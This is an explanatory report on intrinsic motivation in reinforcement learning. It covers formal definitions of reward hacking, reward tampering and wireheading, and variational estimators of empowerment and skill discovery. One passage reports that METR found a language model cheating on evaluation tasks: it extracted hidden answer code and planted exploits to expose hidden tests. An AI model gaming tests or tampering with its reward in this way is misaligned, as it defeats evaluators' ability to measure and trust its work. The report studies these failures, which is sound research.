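# Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning, Reward Design and Reward Hacking

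## Intrinsic rewards, task rewards and what it means to game them

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program improves its behaviour by trial and error, guided by a numerical score called a reward. The designer usually writes the reward for one job, such as 1 for winning at backgammon and 0 for losing. Intrinsic motivation replaces or supplements that score with a number the program computes from its own experience, such as how badly it predicted what it just saw or how much its actions can change its surroundings. Researchers use these numbers to make programs explore and learn skills before anyone gives them a task. Programs often find ways to increase the number that are of no use to anyone, which is a form of reward hacking.

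### States, actions and returns

The agent is the learning program, and its environment is whatever it interacts with. At each time step, the environment is in some state, the agent takes an action, the environment moves to a new state, and the agent receives a reward. A policy is the rule the agent uses to choose actions from what it has observed. It can be deterministic, with one fixed action for each state, or stochastic, with a probability for each action. The standard mathematical model of this interaction is the Markov decision process, or MDP, which consists of the set of states, the set of actions, the probabilities of moving from one state to another, a starting distribution, a reward function and a discount factor. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action.

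The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. The return of a single run is the discounted sum

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

and the value of a policy π, written J(π), is the return it earns on average. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 that arrives 14 steps from now adds only about 0.23 to the return. An optimal policy is one whose value no other policy exceeds, and reinforcement-learning algorithms are methods for getting close to one without knowing in advance how the environment works.

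The return is a sum of rewards, so a reward of zero adds nothing to it. Barto (2012), in *Intrinsic Motivation and Reinforcement Learning*, notes that in many problems nearly all rewards are zero, and the first nonzero reward comes only at the end of a long sequence of actions. Researchers call such rewards sparse. Aubret, Matignon and Hassas (2023), in *An Information-Theoretic Perspective on Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, in which the agent moves between rooms and scores only when it picks up an object or reaches an exit. An agent ordinarily explores by taking the best action known so far and occasionally a random one. This works when almost every action brings some reward, but it fails badly when rewards are sparse. If an agent has four actions and only one particular sequence of 14 earns a reward, choosing actions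 at random produces that sequence about once in 268 million tries. Until then, the agent has no basis for preferring one action to another.

A designer can write a denser reward by hand, with small payments for progress along the way. Aubret and colleagues object that this takes expert knowledge and tends to produce errors, and for some tasks it is circular. To pay a robot correctly for getting nearer its goal in a maze, the designer needs the length of the shortest path from every point, and someone who has that has already solved the maze. An intrinsic reward avoids the problem because it makes no reference to the maze at all. The usual recipe is to train the agent on a weighted sum,

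r = task reward + λ × intrinsic reward,

where the task reward stands for what the designer wants done and the weight λ sets how much the other term matters. An intrinsic reward in that position is a bonus.

### The critic inside the agent

In the textbook diagram, the agent receives reward from the critic, a component of the environment that scores what the agent does. In *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, Singh, Barto and Chentanez split this environment into an external environment, which is the world, and an internal environment, which is everything inside the animal or robot except the part that learns from reward. The internal environment contains the critic, along with memories and bodily states such as blood sugar, so the "agent" of the theory is only one component of the organism. They made this change because researchers normally build a new reward function for each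 problem, whereas an animal carries one motivational system from problem to problem.

Singh and colleagues tried the idea in a simulated playroom containing a light switch, a ball, a bell, a toy monkey and two blocks that turn music on and off. The monkey cries out only if the room is dark, the music is playing and the bell rings. Arranging this takes 14 steps, partly because the agent has to turn the light on to tell the blocks apart and then turn it off again. Whenever a salient event occurs, meaning a change in light or sound, the critic gives a reward of τ(1 − P), where τ is a constant and P is the probability that the agent's learned model had assigned to the event, so surprising events earn more. As the agent repeats an event, its model improves, P rises, the reward shrinks, and the agent moves on to something harder. On the task of making the monkey cry out, averaged over 100 repetitions,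 an agent with the intrinsic reward had a clear advantage over one with the task reward alone. However, the designers chose which events count as salient, and they chose changes in light and sound, which the task depends on.

Psychologists use "intrinsic" differently. Oudeyer and Kaplan, in *How can we define intrinsic motivation?*, cite the psychologists Ryan and Deci, who call an activity intrinsically motivated when a person does it for its inherent satisfaction and extrinsically motivated when it serves some separable outcome, regardless of where the reward originates. A child who does homework to avoid punishment has an external and extrinsic motive. If she does it to get a good job one day, the motive is internal, since nobody is threatening her, but still extrinsic. The motive is intrinsic only if she does it because she enjoys the mathematics. Oudeyer and Kaplan write, "Intrinsic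 is not a synonym of internal", and complain that roboticists had been treating it as one.

In the diagram with the internal critic, every reward comes from inside, so a reward's source can't tell us whether it is intrinsic or extrinsic. Barto and Şimşek, in *Intrinsic Motivation For Reinforcement Learning Systems*, accept that "all reward is intrinsic" in this sense. They instead call a reward extrinsic if someone designed it for a particular problem and intrinsic if it helps with learning a wide class of problems. Oudeyer and Kaplan prefer a criterion from the psychologist Daniel Berlyne, under which an intrinsic reward must come from comparing pieces of information, such as what the agent expected and what it saw, regardless of what they mean. A drive to seek surprise meets this criterion, but a drive to seek food does not. Barto later came to see intrinsic and extrinsic reward as a continuum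 with no clean boundary.

The two criteria overlap enough to give a working definition. From here on, an intrinsic reward is one that the system computes from the agent's own experience, model or outputs, without reference to a particular task.

### Entropy, divergence and mutual information

Many intrinsic rewards are quantities from information theory, and three of them recur throughout the subject. Their unit is the bit if the logarithm has base 2 and the nat if it is the natural logarithm.

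The entropy of a random quantity X measures how uncertain its value is:

H(X) = −Σ p(x) log p(x).

A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, and a coin with two heads has none.

The Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, measures how far one probability distribution p lies from another, q:

KL(p‖q) = Σ p(x) log [p(x)/q(x)].

If a coin is fair but a gambler believes it lands heads 90% of the time, the divergence of his belief q from the truth p is about 0.74 bits. Swapping the two distributions changes the result. If the coin lands heads 90% of the time and the gambler believes it is fair, the divergence is about 0.53 bits.

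Mutual information measures how much, on average, knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another:

I(X;Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y),

where H(X|Y) is the uncertainty about X that remains once Y is known. If a friend sees a fair coin land and always reports it truthfully, report and coin share 1 bit; if she is right 90% of the time they share about 0.53 bits, and if she guesses without looking they share nothing. Mutual information is also a KL divergence, between the joint distribution of X and Y and the distribution they would have if they were independent. Empowerment, for example, is the largest mutual information achievable between an agent's action sequence and the state it ends in.

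### Two definitions of reward hacking

A well-known boat in a racing game went round in circles collecting power-ups instead of following the course. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, use the phrase for cases like this one, where optimising an imperfect proxy for the true reward leads to poor performance on the true reward. Their formal definition concerns a pair of reward functions. Let J₁ and J₂ be the values that two reward functions assign to policies. The pair is hackable, relative to some set of policies, if the set contains two policies π and π′ such that

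J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′).

A proxy reward and a true reward are a hackable pair if some change of policy scores higher under the proxy but lower under the true reward. Otherwise, the pair is unhackable.

Their example is a robot that cleans a house with an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, where the owner values each clean room at 1. If the robot's reward counts only the attic, cleaning the attic scores higher than cleaning the other two rooms (1 against 0), but the owner values it less (1 against 2), so the pair is hackable. If the reward counts the attic and the bedroom, the pair is unhackable, because the proxy sometimes ties where the owner has a preference but never reverses one. Ignoring fine differences in value can also be harmless or harmful. Counting every room as 1 is safe when the true values are 1 for the attic, 1.5 for the bedroom and 2 for the kitchen. It is unsafe if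 the kitchen is worth 3, because the robot then scores cleaning the attic and bedroom (truly worth 2.5) above cleaning the kitchen alone (truly worth 3).

A designer can almost never expect an unhackable proxy if all policies are allowed. Skalse and colleagues give an argument for policies with memory. Suppose a pair of rewards is unhackable and neither reward is indifferent among all policies. Take one policy that is best on both rewards and one that is worst on both, and form mixtures by tossing a weighted coin at the start of a run to decide which of the two to follow throughout. As the weight on the best policy goes from 0 to 1, the value of the mixture rises from the minimum to the maximum on both rewards. Any other policy π therefore matches some mixture with weight α on the first reward and some mixture with weight β on the second. If α and β differ, the mixture halfway between them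 has a higher value than π on one reward and a lower value on the other, which makes the pair hackable and contradicts the assumption. So α equals β for every policy, and the two rewards rank all policies identically.

They reach the same conclusion for policies without memory, and even for the set of nearly optimal policies. They find that interesting unhackable pairs are guaranteed to exist only when the set of policies is finite. Their definition is deliberately strict, and by their own account arguably too strict, since it counts a policy with low proxy reward and high true reward as a problem even if no training run would ever encounter it. Hackability also means only that hacking is possible, so an agent may never do it.

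Laidlaw and colleagues propose a looser test in *Correlated Proxies* (2024). They start from a reference policy, such as typical human driving, and require the proxy to correlate with the true reward under that policy, as average speed correlates with shorter commutes. The proxy is hackable if the policy that is best for it earns less true reward than the reference policy. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) gives the condition as J(π*) < J(π_ref), where J is the true value, π* is the best policy for the proxy and π_ref is the reference. This matches ordinary usage better, because behaviour counts as reward hacking only when it is worse than what people had before. But it fits intrinsic rewards awkwardly. A reward for surprise isn't designed to track a particular task, so it may fail the correlation requirement, in which case the definition does not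 apply.

Work on intrinsic motivation often uses "reward hacking" in a narrower sense. In *BAMDP Shaping*, Lidayan, Dennis and Russell (2024) define it as convergence to behaviour that maximises the composite reward (the task reward plus the bonus) to the detriment of the real reward. In one of their examples, an agent that earns a bonus for unpredictable observations gets stuck in front of a noisy television, a screen flipping channels at random. In another, an agent that earns a bonus for accurate predictions sits facing a blank wall. *Potential-Based Reward Shaping For Intrinsic Motivation* (2024) uses the word in the same sense: a bonus that leaves the set of optimal policies unchanged cannot be "hacked" by an agent that has converged to one of them.

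The two senses differ in ordinary cases. Suppose an agent spends the first half of its training watching the television, loses the bonus as its critic adapts, and finishes with the best policy for the task. In the narrower sense it has not hacked its reward, because only the final behaviour counts, though it has wasted a lot of training. The definition of Skalse and colleagues applies to the rewards themselves, and under it a bonus for watching television is hackable with respect to almost any task. However, their theorem covers only rewards that depend on just the state and the action. Many intrinsic rewards depend on everything the agent has seen so far, and Lidayan and colleagues point out that adding such a term generally leaves a composite that is no longer a valid reward function for the original MDP. The theorem is therefore a strong reason to be suspicious of intrinsic rewards, but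 it is a proof only for those whose critic stays fixed.

### Tampering with the reward

Both definitions assume that the reward is computed as the designer intended, but an agent might interfere with the computation. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) calls this reward tampering and distinguishes between altering the reward function itself and altering the information that goes into it. The "delusion box" of the theoretical literature, which an agent uses to feed its own sensors data that produce high reward, is an example of the second kind. The older term "wireheading" comes from experiments such as one in which rats could press a button to stimulate the pleasure centre of their brains through an electrode, and kept pressing it until they forgot to eat and sleep. The paper also cites a bug in some versions of Super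 Mario that lets a player run arbitrary code from inside the game, which a capable enough agent could use to set its score directly.

They distinguish tampering from merely gaming a reward function. Skalse and colleagues count tampering as a special case of reward hacking and regard the boundary as imprecise, because a reward function could in principle penalise tampering if the state records its effects. The distinction is still worth keeping for intrinsic rewards. The agent at the noisy television has not altered its critic, and it is rewarded for real prediction errors. An agent that overwrote the stored value of its prediction error would be wireheading, and a better measure of surprise would not stop it.

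Current language models also game scores. On 26 June METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, published its attempt to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's time horizon is the length of software task, measured in skilled human working time, that it completes half the time. METR detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same agent set-up. In one task the model extracted hidden source code that set out the expected answer, and elsewhere it put exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal the hidden tests. The estimate depends heavily on how METR treats these attempts. It is about 11.3 hours if METR counts them as failures, more than 270 hours if it counts them as successes, and 71 hours, with an interval from 13 to 11,400, if it discards them. METR considers none of the three a robust measurement.

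Cheating of this kind does not by itself prove that the model hacked its reward in training. The model does not learn from its evaluation score, and METR believes that prompts and the exact wording of tasks also affect how often models cheat. Training that rewarded passing tests by any means is a plausible cause, but showing this would take evidence from the training runs about which behaviour earned reward.

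### Where the failure arises

How to fix a failure depends on where the fault lies, which none of these definitions specifies. From here on, this report sorts failures into three categories, which don't come from any of the works above. In a faulty estimate, the learned approximation of an intrinsic reward is wrong and the agent gains reward from the error. In a wrong optimum, the system computes the intrinsic reward correctly, but the best policy for it is not what the designer wanted. In a displaced task, the best policy for the task reward plus bonus differs from the best policy for the task reward alone.

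Barto and Şimşek warned early on about the last of these. An intrinsic reward, they argued, in effect redefines the problem the agent is solving, so the agent may pursue intrinsic goals at the expense of the task. They suggested making such rewards fade with time. The same behaviour can fall into different categories depending on the set-up. If an agent's only reward is surprise and it settles in front of the television, it has found a wrong optimum. If the agent also has a maze to solve, it may still solve it when λ is small, but when λ is large it returns to the television, and the bonus has displaced the task.

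## Variational information maximisation and empowerment

An agent that earns reward for surprise looks for things it cannot predict. An agent can also earn reward for control. In 2005 Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv proposed a measure of how much an agent's actions determine where it ends up, and they called it empowerment. They treated the world as a communication channel: the agent puts in a sequence of actions, and some time later a state comes out. The capacity of a channel is the most information anyone can send through it by choosing the inputs well, and the empowerment of a state is the capacity of the channel that starts there:

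E(s) = max over ω of I(a; s′ | s).

Here a is a sequence of K actions, s′ is the state after the last of them, and ω(a|s), called the source, is a probability distribution over sequences. Randomness that the agent can't influence adds nothing to the mutual information, since the agent's actions don't help predict what the noisy television is showing.

The action distribution that achieves the channel capacity is hypothetical. *Empowerment* (2013) points out that an empowerment-driven agent acts according to a different distribution. Someone at a crossroads has high empowerment because of the roads she could take, and she loses some of it by walking down one.

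### Counting what the agent can reach

In a deterministic world, empowerment is the logarithm of the number of distinct states the agent can reach in K steps. Mohamed and Rezende (2015) derive this in an appendix to *Variational Information Maximisation for Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*. For example, an agent on a grid might have five actions (up, down, left, right and stay). With K = 1, it can reach five cells from open floor, so its empowerment there is log₂ 5 = 2.32 bits. In a corner, walls block two of the moves, so it can reach only three cells and its empowerment is log₂ 3 = 1.58 bits.

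Mohamed and Rezende show that the optimal source weights each sequence by one over the number of sequences that end in the same state. In the corner, three of the five actions leave the agent in place, so each gets probability 1/9, and the two that move it get 1/3 each. The agent then lands on all three cells equally often. Choosing uniformly among the five actions would keep it in place 60% of the time and convey only 1.37 bits.

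The same counting works for longer horizons, provided the room is large and empty:

| K | Action sequences | Reachable cells, open floor | Empowerment, open floor | Reachable cells, corner | Empowerment, corner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 5 | 2.32 bits | 3 | 1.58 bits |
| 2 | 25 | 13 | 3.70 bits | 6 | 2.58 bits |
| 5 | 3,125 | 61 | 5.93 bits | 21 | 4.39 bits |
| 10 | 9,765,625 | 221 | 7.79 bits | 66 | 6.04 bits |

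Counting reachable states no longer gives the capacity when outcomes are random. If two actions lead to different states but the environment swaps the outcomes 10% of the time, the agent can reach both states with either action. The capacity is only 0.53 bits, the same as for the friend who is right about the coin 90% of the time.

For noisy channels the standard method is the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm. It starts from any source, works out the distribution of final states for every sequence, and compares each with the average over the current source. It then reweights the sequences by

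ω_new(a|s) ∝ ω(a|s) × exp KL(p(s′|a,s) ‖ p(s′|s))

and repeats until the weights settle. Sequences with distinctive outcomes gain probability, and sequences that duplicate others lose it.

The Blahut–Arimoto algorithm has to visit every action sequence. With N actions there are Nᴷ sequences of length K, so one more step of lookahead multiplies the work by N, as *Belief-Based Maximum Occupancy Principle and Active Inference* (2026) notes of its own exact calculation. Mohamed and Rezende put the total computation at order NᴷS², where S is the number of states. If a state is a black-and-white image of 20×20 pixels, S is 2⁴⁰⁰, or about 10¹²⁰. *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation* (2014) describes one workaround, which is to keep only the sequences that contribute most and build longer ones from them. But the algorithm also needs the probability of every outcome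 of every sequence, which an agent learning by trial and error doesn't have.

### The Barber–Agakov bound

Mohamed and Rezende replaced the exact calculation with a lower bound that David Barber and Felix Agakov had published in 2003. Start from the definition of mutual information, applied to actions and final state:

I(a; s′|s) = H(a|s) − H(a|s′,s).

The agent knows the first term, the entropy of the source, because it chose the source. The second term is the uncertainty about the actions that remains for someone who has seen where the agent started and finished:

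H(a|s′,s) = −E[log p(a|s′,s)],

where the average runs over sequences from the source and the states they lead to. Computing the posterior p(a|s′,s) takes the transition probabilities, which are the thing the agent lacks. So put in its place some other distribution q(a|s′,s), a decoder that guesses the actions from the two states. The average then becomes

−E[log q(a|s′,s)] = H(a|s′,s) + E[KL(p(a|s′,s) ‖ q(a|s′,s))].

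A KL divergence is never negative, so the substitution can only make the remaining uncertainty look larger, and the information look smaller:

I(a; s′|s) ≥ H(a|s) + E[log q(a|s′,s)].

The two sides differ by the expected KL divergence between the true posterior and the decoder, which is zero when the decoder equals the posterior.

Suppose an agent has two equally likely actions that lead to two distinct states. The action distribution has an entropy of 1 bit, and since the final state reveals the action, the mutual information is also 1 bit. If the decoder gives the true action a probability of 0.9, the bound is 1 + log₂ 0.9 ≈ 0.85 bits. The 0.15-bit gap is the KL divergence between the true posterior, which gives the action taken a probability of 1, and the decoder's distribution. A decoder that always gives each action a probability of 0.5 yields a bound of zero. One that gives the true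 action a probability of only 0.1 yields about −2.32 bits, which is a valid lower bound but uninformative, because mutual information is never negative.

The transition probabilities now appear only in the average, so the agent can estimate the right-hand side by acting, recording what happened and averaging log q. *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) derives the same bound for single actions as the "inverse model trick" and distinguishes two inequalities that are easy to confuse. The computed value is a lower bound on the information conveyed by the agent's current actions, which is itself a lower bound on the empowerment because the agent's current distribution over actions may not be the best one. The paper adds that the opposite approach, predicting the next state and comparing the predictions, is usually much harder to learn.

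### Mohamed and Rezende's algorithm

The bound has two adjustable parts, the decoder q and the source ω, and the algorithm improves them in turn.

Training the decoder is ordinary supervised learning. Each stretch of K steps in the agent's past provides a start state, a final state and the actions in between. The decoder is a neural network that learns by maximum likelihood to predict those actions from the two states. It predicts them one at a time, each conditional on the one before, so the computation grows in proportion to K. When the observations are images, a convolutional network first turns them into state vectors, and it is trained jointly with the rest of the model.

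With the decoder fixed, the best source has a closed form. Let

u(s,a) = E[ln q(a|s′,s)],

averaged over the states that a leads to. This measures how reliably the decoder recovers the sequence a from its result. Then

ω*(a|s) = exp(βu(s,a)) / Z(s), with Z(s) = Σ exp(βu(s,a)),

where the sum runs over all sequences and β is a constant, which we can set to 1 for now. Sequences that leave a recognisable result get more probability. Putting ω* back into the bound gives a value of (1/β) ln Z(s). In the example with two actions, u is ln 0.9 for both, so Z is 1.8, and ln 1.8 is 0.59 nats, or 0.85 bits, as before.

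Unfortunately Z(s) has one term for every sequence, so the exponential cost has come back. Mohamed and Rezende avoid the sum by rearranging the formula for ω*:

βu(s,a) = ln ω*(a|s) + ln Z(s).

The right-hand side is the logarithm of a proper probability distribution plus a number that depends only on the state. They therefore train one network h(a|s) to play the part of the distribution and another, ψ(s), to play the part of the number, by minimising the squared error

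[β ln q(a|s′,s) − ln h(a|s) − ψ(s)]²

over sampled experience. If the fit is perfect, ψ(s) equals ln Z(s), and the estimate of empowerment is ψ(s)/β. From then on, one pass through the network gives a value for any state.

The constant β comes from a limit on the entropy of the source. When actions are continuous, such as forces, the source can keep spreading over ever larger values (in Gaussian models its variance diverges). Mohamed and Rezende therefore keep H(a|s) below a threshold, which changes the objective to (1/β)H(a|s) + E[ln q(a|s′,s)]. With β = 1, this is the Barber–Agakov bound.

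The agent still needs a rule for choosing actions. Mohamed and Rezende use the simplest, a greedy rule that picks the available action with the highest expected empowerment afterwards. They list alternatives, such as planning for the discounted sum of empowerment over many steps, or using the change in empowerment from one state to the next as a shaping term. *Adversarial Imitation via Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Qureshi, Yip and Boots, 2018) later used such a shaping term, with K = 1, while learning a task reward from expert demonstrations. The agent could also sample its actions from the source, but it would then behave erratically, because the optimal source spreads the agent evenly over all the states it can reach. In an empty room, the greedy agent moves away from the walls and then has little reason to go anywhere, whereas an agent that followed the source would keep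 moving.

### The experiments

The agents in these experiments received no task reward. In the grid worlds they saw only pixels and planned with a horizon of K = 5. Mohamed and Rezende first tested whether the bound agrees with the exact value, using static rooms with at most 400 states, where Blahut–Arimoto is still feasible. They computed the exact empowerment of every location, and then the variational estimate from 20×20 images of the same rooms. The two maps matched, with empowerment highest at the centre of the large room, at the centre of the cross-shaped room, and near both doors in the two-room environment.

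For the two-room environment, they report a correlation of 1.00 and an R² of 0.90. If R² referred to the best-fitting straight line, it would be the square of the correlation, and the two numbers would be nearly the same. Presumably it measures agreement with the exact values, in which case the estimates put locations in almost exactly the right order but are shifted or stretched. This makes no difference to a greedy agent, which only compares states. It could matter if someone used the estimate as a bonus, because the size of the bonus would depend on both the estimate's scale and the weight λ.

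In the remaining environments, objects move or the agent can move them, which makes the exact calculation infeasible. Mohamed and Rezende first repeated an earlier experiment with boxes. Empowerment was low around a fixed box, which blocks the way, and high around a box the agent could push. When a locked door separated two rooms, empowerment was highest near the key until the agent picked it up, and then highest near the door. In a maze that slowly filled with lava, the agent built a wall at the entrance to a corridor and sat behind it, and it did much the same with bricks in a single corridor. In a physics simulation that represented the agent and a predator as rolling spheres, the agent learned to escape when the predator chased it.

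The lava and the predator work the same way. Being caught sends the agent to a new random location (for the lava, the paper says only that the agent resets), so we can no longer predict where it will be from its earlier actions. Death, or its equivalent in a simulation, therefore breaks the channel between the agent's actions and its future state, and an agent that maximises empowerment avoids it without being told to survive.

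These demonstrations are weaker evidence than the static comparison. They show sensible behaviour in small worlds that the experimenters built so that control and sensible behaviour would coincide, and there is no exact value to compare with. Other researchers have since had trouble with the method in continuous settings. *Scaling Empowered Agents* (Ji, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested its own implementation, since no public code existed, on a simulated four-legged robot in a closed arena. The method was unstable and the robot largely stayed where it was. The method also failed to find the high-empowerment region in two much simpler tests, a pendulum and a ball in a box, consistent with an earlier group's result. These findings deserve some caution because they rest on three training runs and a reimplementation by researchers proposing a competing method. But the original paper tested continuous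 control only in the predator scenario, so it offers little evidence against them.

### What the lower bound protects against

None of these papers explains what the inequality guarantees when an agent is trained on it, so the following argument is this report's own. With a fixed source, β = 1, and experience that the decoder has not trained on, a poor decoder can only lower the average score. The Barber–Agakov bound therefore protects against a problem with prediction-error rewards, which are higher when the agent's model of the world is bad.

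But the agent compares states with each other, and lower bounds can rank them wrongly even when none of the estimates is too high. Suppose one room offers 4 bits of control, of which the decoder captures 2, and another offers 3, of which it captures 2.8 because the agent has spent more time there. The agent prefers the second room and collects more data in it, which improves the decoder where it was already good.

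Overfitting removes the protection. If an agent's actions have no effect but every image contains a unique speck of noise, a large enough decoder can memorise which action sequence went with which image and give each sequence a probability near 1. With five actions and K = 5, the source can have an entropy of 11.6 bits, so the estimate of control on the training data can be as high as 11.6 bits when the true value is zero. Scoring the decoder on fresh experience would expose the error. Mohamed and Rezende do all their computation on small batches of recent experience, and they describe no separate data for scoring.

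The greedy agent uses ψ rather than the bound itself, and because ψ comes from a regression, it can be too high or too low. In one idealised case, where the sequences come from h and ψ fits exactly in every state, ψ(s) equals ln Z(s) minus the divergence KL(h ‖ ω*), so it is never too high. A network that shares its parameters across all states doesn't guarantee this, especially for states the agent has seldom visited.

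Choosing the maximum makes the problem worse. Suppose nine possible next states all have a true empowerment of 3 bits, and the errors in ψ are independent and normal with a standard deviation of half a bit. The state with the highest estimate will then have an estimated empowerment of about 3.7 bits on average. An agent that goes to that state and keeps learning will eventually correct the overestimate, but an agent that learns from a fixed data set will not.

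The constant β can also break the inequality. With β = 0.5, a perfectly fitted ψ gives 1.85 bits in the two-action example, where the true value is 1 bit, because the formula includes the entropy of the source twice. For discrete actions, β must be at least 1 for the result to remain a lower bound.

### How much information a sample can certify

There is also a general limit on estimating mutual information from data. McAllester and Stratos (2018), in *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information*, consider any procedure that takes N samples of a pair of quantities and returns a number which, whatever the distribution, lies at or below the true mutual information with probability at least 0.99. They prove that for N of at least 50 this number will, with probability at least 0.96, be no larger than

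2 ln N + 5 nats.

A million samples can therefore certify at most about 33 nats (47 bits) of mutual information. Certifying 100 nats would take more than 10²⁰ samples. *Wasserstein Dependency Measure for Representation Learning* (2019) describes the same limitation, stating that the required sample size is exponential in the mutual information.

The reason is that samples miss rare events. McAllester and Stratos first prove a simpler version for KL divergence. Suppose we know a distribution p and want a safe lower bound on KL(p‖q) from N samples of q. Consider a second distribution q̃ that draws from p with probability 1/N and from q otherwise. KL(p‖q̃) is at most ln N. Yet at least a quarter of the time, N samples from q̃ contain no draw from p, and then they are distributed exactly like samples from q. A procedure that is safe for q̃ must therefore usually stay below ln N when given samples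 from q, however large KL(p‖q) is. The proof for mutual information uses a similar construction for entropy.

*Learning Efficient Representation for Intrinsic Motivation* (Zhao, Tiomkin and Abbeel, 2019) cites this result as the reason sampling methods for empowerment work only in low-dimensional spaces. That seems too strong for Mohamed and Rezende's estimator. In their grid worlds with five actions, the mutual information can't exceed 8 nats, which is below the ceiling for even 50 samples. More importantly, the theorem applies in full to estimators that treat both quantities as unknown, but an agent knows the entropy of its own source. It only has to estimate the decoder's average log-probability, and McAllester and Stratos note that such cross-entropy estimates are not subject to this limit. If a decoder recovers nearly all of 10,000 fresh sequences from a source with 100 nats of entropy,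 that is good evidence of nearly 100 nats of mutual information, although the theorem's ceiling for 10,000 samples is only 23. The hard part is training a decoder that can do this for sequences outside its training data.

McAllester and Stratos suggest estimating two entropies separately, each by a cross-entropy, and subtracting one from the other. The result is neither a lower nor an upper bound, but in their synthetic experiments it did better than the variational bounds. Zhao and colleagues avoid sampling for the information estimate by assuming a convenient form for the channel. They train networks to map images and action sequences into a space where the final state is a linear function of the actions plus Gaussian noise. The capacity of such a channel can be computed exactly by water-filling, which divides a fixed amount of signal power among the directions in which the actions have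 the most effect. On a pendulum, the resulting empowerment map resembled the one from the known physics, and an agent with no other reward learned to swing the pendulum up and balance it. However, the answer is exact only for the learned linear channel, and it depends on the total signal power, which the designer has to choose.

### Estimators from 2024 to 2026

Most later work has dropped fixed action sequences. A sequence chosen in advance cannot react to anything, so it understates control in a noisy world. Someone crossing ice can correct her course after every slip, and she has more control than someone who commits to five steps with her eyes shut. The newer estimators therefore use skills: a skill is a policy that receives a code z, and empowerment becomes the largest mutual information between the code and the states that follow. (Methods that learn skills for their own sake are the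 subject of the next section.)

This makes the amount of data a bigger problem. Levy, Allievi and Konidaris (2024) point out in *Latent-Predictive Empowerment* that estimating the bound for one set of skills in one state means running many skills from that state. Finding the maximum means repeating this for many candidate sets and many states. Their earlier algorithm compared potentially thousands of slightly altered policies per update, which in practice required a simulator. Their replacement favours skills that take different actions, but applies a penalty when different actions lead to the same final state. Most of the data for this can come from a model that predicts a compressed summary of the final state, so the agent needs no full simulator. In their experiments, the agent learned sets of skills about as large as those the earlier algorithm learned with a simulator.

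An estimate can also measure an agent's effective empowerment, which is the information its current policy conveys, rather than its potential empowerment, which is the maximum over policies. *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents* (2025) estimates effective empowerment from the text of language-model agents' interactions and proposes it as a proxy for capability. In *Measuring Empowerment from Offline Data for Intrinsically Motivated Exploration*, Garg, Myers and colleagues (2026) seek to estimate potential empowerment, and they object that estimates based on the current policy can be a very weak bound on it.

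Garg and colleagues also aim to estimate empowerment from recorded data alone. A decoder checks whether outcomes match the agent's intention, but a recording of unknown origin doesn't include that intention. Garg and colleagues instead model where each skill would lead over time, which they can learn from recorded transitions with the same kind of step-by-step updates that reinforcement learning uses to estimate values. They then adjust the skills to make their destinations more distinct, with a penalty that keeps the skills close to the recorded actions, and calculate empowerment from the model. The estimate improved exploration when they used it in later online training. However, it is no longer guaranteed to be a lower bound, because the densities it compares are learned.

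In the largest demonstration so far, Ji, Lin and colleagues trained two policies together in a system called Skills Estimate Empowerment. In each episode, the first policy moves the agent somewhere, and the second then carries out a randomly chosen skill from there. A classifier predicts the skill from the starting point and a later state. The skills' average score is used both to estimate empowerment at the starting point and to reward the first policy. In a simplified version of Minecraft with 22 possible achievements, the agent reached 7 or 8 per run without any task reward, compared with about 5.5 for the best earlier method of intrinsic exploration. It gathered wood, built a crafting table, made tools and avoided zombies.

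The proper lower bound on empowerment includes a normalising term that, according to Ji, Lin and colleagues, discourages exploration. The agent managed more than 9 achievements without the term and far fewer with it present throughout training, but without it the scores no longer estimated empowerment. As a compromise, they left the term out at first and then phased it in. They also defined empowerment only over the agent's inventory, because an agent with full control over its health would also have skills that reduce it. As in the playroom of Singh and colleagues, the designers decided in advance which changes would count towards the reward.

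Continuous states cause a further problem that better estimation does not remove. Two final positions of a robot's leg that differ only slightly are distinct states, and an accurate enough decoder can tell them apart. When Ji, Lin and colleagues defined empowerment over all 42 variables of the four-legged robot and its arena, one version of their system scored high on mutual information while the robot did nothing meaningful. They describe this as overfitting to small perturbations, and part of their remedy was to add noise to the states before passing them to the classifier. Garg and colleagues describe the extreme case, in which both the world and the skills are deterministic. Mutual information then reaches its maximum as long as no two skills pass through the same state, however close their paths are.

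In these cases the empowerment estimate may be correct. Ji, Levine and colleagues (2026) prove in *The Geometry of Empowerment* that when states are discrete and the possible task rewards are spread evenly in all directions, high empowerment guarantees a certain level of ability to adapt to a task the agent learns about later. When states are continuous, a state can have unlimited empowerment and still offer almost no such ability. If an agent settles in such a state because its classifier has memorised noise, its estimate is faulty and more data will help. If its tiny movements really are distinguishable, the empowerment objective has the wrong optimum, and a better estimator would only make the agent reach it sooner.

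## Learning distinguishable skills without a task reward

The bound used to estimate a state's empowerment can also train behaviour directly. The agent draws a random label z, say a number from 1 to 30, and follows the corresponding skill π(a|s,z). The decoder, called the discriminator in this literature, predicts the label from the states the agent visits, and the agent receives a higher reward when the decoder gives the correct label a higher probability.

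Gregor, Rezende and Wierstra (2016), in *Variational Intrinsic Control*, let the discriminator see the state s₀ where a skill starts and the state s_f where it ends. With z in place of the actions, the Barber–Agakov bound is

I(z; s_f|s₀) ≥ H(z|s₀) + E[log q(z|s₀,s_f)],

and the reward for one run is that run's contribution to the right-hand side:

r = log q(z|s₀,s_f) − log p(z|s₀),

where p is the distribution from which the agent draws its labels. Training repeats a short loop:

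1. The agent draws a label from p and follows the matching skill until it ends.
2. The discriminator guesses the label, and the guess sets the reward.
3. A reinforcement-learning algorithm adjusts the policy to earn more of this reward.
4. Supervised learning adjusts the discriminator, so that it gives the true label more probability after that outcome.
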